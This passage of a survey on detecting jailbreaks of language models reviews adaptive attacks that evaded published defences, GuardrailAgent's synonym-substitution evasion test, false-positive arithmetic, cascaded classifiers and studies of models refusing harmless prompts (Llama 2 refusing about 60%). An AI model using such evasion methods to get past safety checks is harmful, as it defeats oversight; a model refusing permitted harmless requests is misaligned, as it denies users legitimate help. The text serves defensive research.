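In the adaptive test, PAIR's success rate rose by at most 8 percentage points over the fixed test, and in one case it fell by 2. All the PAIR rates are even numbers, which suggests that Lin and colleagues used 50 requests, so an 8-point rise would be only four more successful attacks. The defences appear to have held up fairly well, but PAIR followed its usual procedure rather than a strategy designed for a particular defence.

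In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that this kind of test is too weak. They define an adaptive attacker as one who changes strategy to counter a defence's design and spends considerable resources doing so. They reported that such attacks bypassed 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

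The 12 defences did not include JailGuard, SmoothLLM, semantic smoothing, erase-and-check or perplexity filtering, so the result doesn't measure how those would perform. The result is still a good reason to distrust low attack success rates from fixed collections of prompts, because developers often use known attacks to design or train a defence, and a new attack may look nothing like them. Nasr and colleagues add that failing to break a defence in an experiment of this kind doesn't prove that it is robust.

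An attacker may succeed by repeating a request without changing the wording. Among requests that had drawn at least one fully compliant answer, Larsen estimated that the median request would need an average of two attempts before the model complied. These were plain requests to fairly small models, but they show how a low success rate per attempt can understate the risk from someone who keeps trying.

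### GuardrailAgent's adaptive test

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a defence that learns from new attacks. A typicality check first compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and flags it if it is too similar. A language model then compares the remaining prompts with summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers. If a prompt passes both steps, the protected model answers it, and another check compares the answer with about 900 answers from earlier jailbreaks. When this last check catches an attack that the earlier steps missed, the system can add the prompt to its collection of known jailbreak prompts.

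With ChatGLM3-6B as the protected model, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of attacks, while the guard model Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0%. GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. It caught every prompt that used either of two well-known role-plays, AIM and DevMode, but its collection already contained jailbreaks from the research that the paper cites as the source of those role-plays. PAIR's more varied prompts were harder to detect, and GuardrailAgent caught 70% to 77% of them, depending on the protected model.

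In an experiment that began with an empty collection and used no outside material, the system learned from attacks it had missed, and the share it detected before the model answered rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. The improvement was much smaller for PAIR and the related method TAP, because their prompts resemble one another less. The system can learn from a missed attack only if the answer check catches it.

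To test the system against an adaptive attacker, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms for up to 20 rounds. They stopped altering a prompt once its similarity to the known jailbreaks fell below the threshold.

| Stage reached | Altered prompts |
|---|---|
| Passed the similarity check | 232 (16.1%) |
| Also passed the strategy check | 48 (3.3%) |
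| Also got a harmful answer | 20 (1.4%) |

The 1.4% success rate for altered prompts understates what an attacker could have achieved. Of the unaltered prompts, 6.9% passed both checks and 4.9% got a harmful answer. An attacker who tried both versions of every prompt would have succeeded on at least 4.9% of the prompts, and on up to 6.3% if the two versions never worked for the same prompt.

The simulated attacker, which knew about only part of the defence, tried to get past the similarity check without feedback from the strategy check or the model's answers. It could therefore keep a synonym that lowered the similarity score even if that synonym ruined the jailbreak. Chang and colleagues suggest that these substitutions did weaken the prompts. The result shows that evading one component is not enough to defeat the system, but it doesn't show how the system would fare against an attacker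 who judged each change by the model's final answer.

The researchers also added instructions to the prompts meant to confuse the agent checking them. The detection rate before the model answered was between 85.9% and 93.1%, compared with 93.1% without the added instructions. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the extra text making the jailbreaks harder to recognise, and they found no instruction that reliably took control of the agent's decision. But they used five standard patterns from earlier research, so this was another test with fixed attacks.

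## How often do the checks misjudge harmless text, and what do they cost?

Most prompts sent to a public chat service are harmless, so even a check with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. If a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, a check that catches 86% of the attacks flags 860 of them. Most of its alarms will be false if it also flags more than 860 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, which is a false positive rate of about 0.09%.

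| False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 860 | 199,800 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 860 | 9,990 | 7.9% |
| 0.1% | 860 | 999 | 46% |

These figures are illustrative, because the share of attacks varies between services and operators rarely know it. But 86% and 20% are close to what JailGuard and CPD Online achieved in their own tests, where 40% to 50% of the prompts were attacks.

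The same calculation works for any service:

odds that an alarm is right = (attacks ∕ harmless prompts) × (detection rate ∕ false positive rate)

If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a check catches 86% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%, the odds that a flagged prompt is an attack are 86 to 999, or about 1 to 12. Catching every attack would raise those odds by only about a sixth, while halving the false positive rate would double them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) therefore evaluates detectors at false positive rates as low as 0.1%. Computer security has long had the same problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of rules for detecting intrusions, cites Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on this "base-rate fallacy".

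*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how the rarity of attacks affects the precision of detectors of hijacked AI agents. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the agents' runs were attacks. If only 0.1% of runs were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be right. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of difficult ones, so its precision also depended on which harmless cases the test included.

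### Do harmless prompts get stable answers?

Answer-consistency checks assume that a harmless prompt gets much the same answer however the user words it. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* tests part of this assumption by checking whether models refuse some versions of a harmless request and accept others. The researchers took 2,000 harmless prompts that look risky and had a program write five paraphrases of each. They put the 10,724 prompts left after filtering to nine models with a fixed safety instruction.

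For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, and scored each pair:

confusion = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift is the average distance between the embeddings of the two prompts' tokens. Probability shift is the difference between the probabilities the model gives those tokens. Perplexity contrast is the difference between the two perplexities on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt's Confusion Index is the average over the five pairs. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index.

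| Model | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Confusion Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2 | 50.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1 | 47.9 |
| o3 | 8.2 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The researchers conclude that how often a model refuses is a weak indicator of how consistently it refuses, citing Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B. On Mistral 7B, the Confusion Rate was about 28% for refusals of the riskiest-looking prompts, compared with 59% for low-risk paraphrases close to the original wording.

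The index is hard to interpret, however, because it rises as the two prompts become less alike. A high value can mean that the model contradicted itself or that even the nearest accepted prompt was not very similar. Llama 2 refused about 60% of the collection, which left fewer accepted prompts for comparison. The paraphrases also needed an embedding similarity of only 0.60 to the original, which is a loose test of equal meaning. The study is good evidence that models refuse many harmless prompts, but it does not show in how many sets of paraphrases a model accepted some and refused others.

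A consistency check depends on that missing number. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts. At that rate, eight versions of a harmless prompt would get a mixture of refusals and answers 32% of the time if the model refused at random, but never if it always refused or answered all eight together. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't guarantee few false alarms, at least for requests that look risky, since nobody would expect a model to refuse a question about Jupiter.

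### Different answers for innocent reasons

Even without refusals, answers can differ. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, measure this by generating k paraphrases of a prompt x and counting how many produce the most common answer:

PC@k(x) = (number of paraphrases that get the most common answer) ∕ k

PC stands for paraphrase consistency. The model always picks its most probable next token, so the variation comes from the wording rather than random sampling.

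In one example, the researchers asked which planet is the largest. The original model, Qwen3-0.6B, named Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, and scored 0.2. After the researchers removed about a third of its parameters and retrained it, the model answered six times that the largest planet is the sun. Its score rose to 0.6, although the answer was wrong.

They also ran ten paraphrases of each of 50 factual questions and 50 arithmetic problems. The original model scored below 0.5 on 64% of the factual questions and 92% of the arithmetic problems. A check that flagged every score below 0.5 would have treated most of these harmless prompts as attacks. Some of the variation came only from answer format, since "4" and "The answer is 4" count as different unless a program groups answers by meaning. Qwen3-0.6B is also very small, and larger models should answer simple factual questions far more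 consistently.

Even a better model would give varied answers to an open-ended request. Ten paraphrases of a request for a cat's name may produce ten different good names and a PC@10 of 0.1. A film scene leaves even more choices open, and a small change in the prompt can lead to a different plot. Paraphrases of an ambiguous question may also differ in meaning. "What's a good time for a marathon?" could become a question about finishing times in one paraphrase and about the season in another, and both answers would be correct.

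Comparing only whether the model complied or refused could avoid most of these false alarms, since all ten cat names are compliant answers. But JailGuard caught less than half as many attacks that way, so it may be more practical to use full comparisons only for tasks with a few fixed answers, such as labelling film reviews.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Perplexity filters tend to flag harmless text that contains foreign words, code or misspellings, as Alon and Kamfonas found with GPT-2. Detectors trained on examples of attacks can also flag harmless text. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems that screen prompts or answers, and its tests included harmless requests disguised in the ways jailbreaks often are. Some were encoded in schemes such as Base64, some were in languages with little training data, some had digits in place of letters, and others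 were role-plays.

Specialised detectors had a median false positive rate of 50.4% on these prompts, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose language models asked to judge whether a request was harmful. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. By contrast, the leading systems flagged at most 1.7% of plainly worded harmless requests.

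Few people send harmless questions in Base64, so the 50% figure greatly overstates the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. The medians also combine all the wrappings and do not show how often a detector flags an ordinary question in a less common language. Still, the medians suggest that many specialised detectors respond to the form of a prompt more than to what the user wants.

Some harmless requests sound dangerous, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested eight detectors on such requests from OR-Bench. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless instructions. They repeated the test after adding dangerous-sounding prompts, labelled harmless, to the training data of seven detectors. In the table, the figure after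 each arrow comes from this repeat.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged (%) | Dangerous-sounding prompts flagged (%) | GCG attacks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 4 | 55 → 26 | 99 → 99 |
| HSF | 5 | 32 → 27 | 38 → 23 |
| Gradient Cuff | 5 | 12 → 8 | 90 → 85 |
| GradSafe | 4 | 9 → 8 | 71 → 67 |
| HiddenDetect | 5 | 6 → 4 | 83 → 80 |
| SmoothLLM | 6 | 4 → 2 | 95 → 81 |
| SaP | 4 | 3 → 1 | 73 → 41 |
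| MTK | 5 | 2 | 95 |

MTK, or manifold trajectory kinetics, is the researchers' own method. It uses the protected model's internal representations to compare a prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. An Isolation Forest, the outlier detector that NegBLEURT Forest also uses, then flags prompts whose average ranks follow an unusual pattern across layers. The researchers expect a jailbreak to look harmful in some layers and harmless in others, while a harmless prompt, such as a question about a cake, stays near other harmless prompts throughout.

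The reference collection already included 200 prompts from OR-Bench, so the figures after the arrows give a fairer comparison. By those figures, SmoothLLM and SaP did as well as MTK on dangerous-sounding prompts but caught fewer attacks. SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to judge the prompt, caught nearly every attack but still flagged a quarter of the harmless requests.

JailGuard was not in that test, but Zhang and colleagues ran its image-and-text version on a similar set of harmless prompts, and it flagged 44.5% of them with one model and 23.6% with another. *SelfGuard* (2026) reports that its detector, also for images and text, flagged 18.4% of harmless prompts with alarming words and 6.9% of harmless role-play prompts.

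Guard models can misjudge harmless text less often. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 1.8% of 1,805 harmless prompts. Its rejection rate was only slightly higher, at 2.2%, on 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which are harmless but contain alarming words. Chang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 misjudged 0.1% of their own harmless prompts and OpenAI's moderation service misjudged 2.2%.

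### Thresholds on real users' prompts

A threshold that flags 5% of one collection of harmless text may flag far more of another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) retested the MTK detector by setting its threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applying that threshold to prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. They then reset the threshold using prompts from real users and measured how many attacks the detector still caught, averaged over 12 kinds of jailbreak.

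| Protected model | Real prompts flagged at the "5%" Dolly threshold (%) | Attacks caught after resetting to 5% (%) | Attacks caught after resetting to 1% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6 | 57.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.6 | 74.2 | 17.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.2 | 60.8 | 16.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 25.2 | 55.4 | 36.9 |

On Llama 2, MTK flagged real users' prompts more than ten times as often as it had flagged dangerous-sounding ones in the original paper. This is probably in large part because its reference collection contained prompts from Dolly and OR-Bench but none from real chats. Windowed perplexity, which has no reference collection, also exceeded its 5% target, with rates of 12% to 17%.

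The four detectors that use a model's internal signals each caught at most 41.6% of attacks on average at the 1% setting. In the example of a million prompts, MTK on Llama 2 would catch about 125 of the 1,000 attacks, and about 1% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. Windowed perplexity caught slightly more on Llama 2, 17.1%, because it detected every prompt from one family of suffix attacks that MTK missed completely. The tests used published attacks that nobody had adapted to evade the detectors.

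### Model calls, delay and access

The checks also differ in how much computation they add and in what they need from the protected model.

| Check | Work per prompt | Access to the protected model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | One pass through a scoring model, which can be small | None |
| Guard model | One pass through the guard | None |
| CPD Online | A running sum over probabilities the model already calculates | Token probabilities |
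| SENTRY | The first ten tokens of an answer, plus their weights | Token probabilities |
| MTK | A comparison with 1,600 reference prompts at each layer | Internal numbers |
| Erase-and-check (up to 20 tokens) | 21 passes through a filter | None |
| JailGuard | Eight answers | Answers only |
| SmoothLLM (ten copies) | Ten answers and a judgement of each | Answers only |
| Semantic smoothing (ten copies) | Ten rewrites, ten answers and a judgement of each | Answers only |

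A company that builds on someone else's model through an API may not get token probabilities and will not get the model's internal numbers. JailGuard would still work, but it would require eight answers for each prompt. The service could generate all eight at the same time, but users would have to wait for the slowest one because JailGuard compares complete answers.

Single-pass checks are much faster. The slowest filter in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), GradSafe, took about 41 milliseconds per prompt. Waibl and colleagues found that the guard model Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds to screen answers for harmful content and cost about 9 cents per 1,000 prompts, or 1 cent when it processed many at once. GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds and cost 95 cents, but caught almost the same share of harmful answers. The slower general-purpose models did better on jailbreaks because they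 raised fewer false alarms on oddly worded harmless requests.

### What to do with a flagged prompt

A false positive does the most damage when the service blocks the prompt outright. Zhang and colleagues advise operators of MTK to use human review instead of silent blocks, but reviewers cost money. At a minute per alarm, the check with a 20% false-positive rate would require about 3,300 hours of review per million harmless prompts, and a check with a 1% rate would require about 180.

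Asking the user again is a milder response. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with impersonation by voice and video, argues that more false alarms are acceptable when an alarm leads to a phone call confirming a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. It also suggests checking only at high-stakes moments, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. If one in 100 payment requests were an attack, a check with an 86% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would be right in 46% of its alarms, compared with 8% if one in 1,000 were.

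Asking the user about a suspicious request works better when the attacker is someone else. If a planted instruction in an email tells an agent to forward private files, the user can say no. But a user attempting a jailbreak can answer a question about the request's purpose with another false claim of permission, and also learns from the question that something in the prompt looked suspicious.

The service can also send flagged prompts to a slower and more accurate check, as CPD Online did with LLaMA Guard. Suppose the 20% check passes its 200,660 alarms to a second check that catches 95% of the remaining attacks and flags 1% of the harmless prompts. The second check would run on only a fifth of the traffic. Together, the two would flag 817 attacks and 1,998 harmless prompts, so 29% of the final alarms would be right. This figure assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both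 tend to flag harmless prompts that contain the word "bomb", the second will correct fewer of the first one's errors.

Anthropic uses this arrangement to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a small classifier that checks every exchange and passes about 10% to a second classifier, which needs roughly three times as much computation. The system used 5.4 times less computation than their earlier single classifier, although much of the saving came from using a less demanding model in the second stage. They then replaced the first stage with a *probe*, a very small classifier that uses numbers the protected model has already computed, and added another probe to the second stage, bringing the total reduction to more than 40-fold.

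The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. But detecting only requests for help with such weapons is easier than recognising every kind of jailbreak, since few harmless prompts come close to the subject.

Harmful requests are harder to tell from harmless ones when they concern cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that such requests closely resemble defensive security work and also look somewhat like ordinary programming. Their system at Google DeepMind passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only about 8% of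 prompts went to the language model. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and made slightly fewer errors, though the margin of error was wide. Because the probe can flag a prompt without the language model checking it, the upper threshold has to be high enough not to flag a security engineer who asks how a known attack works.
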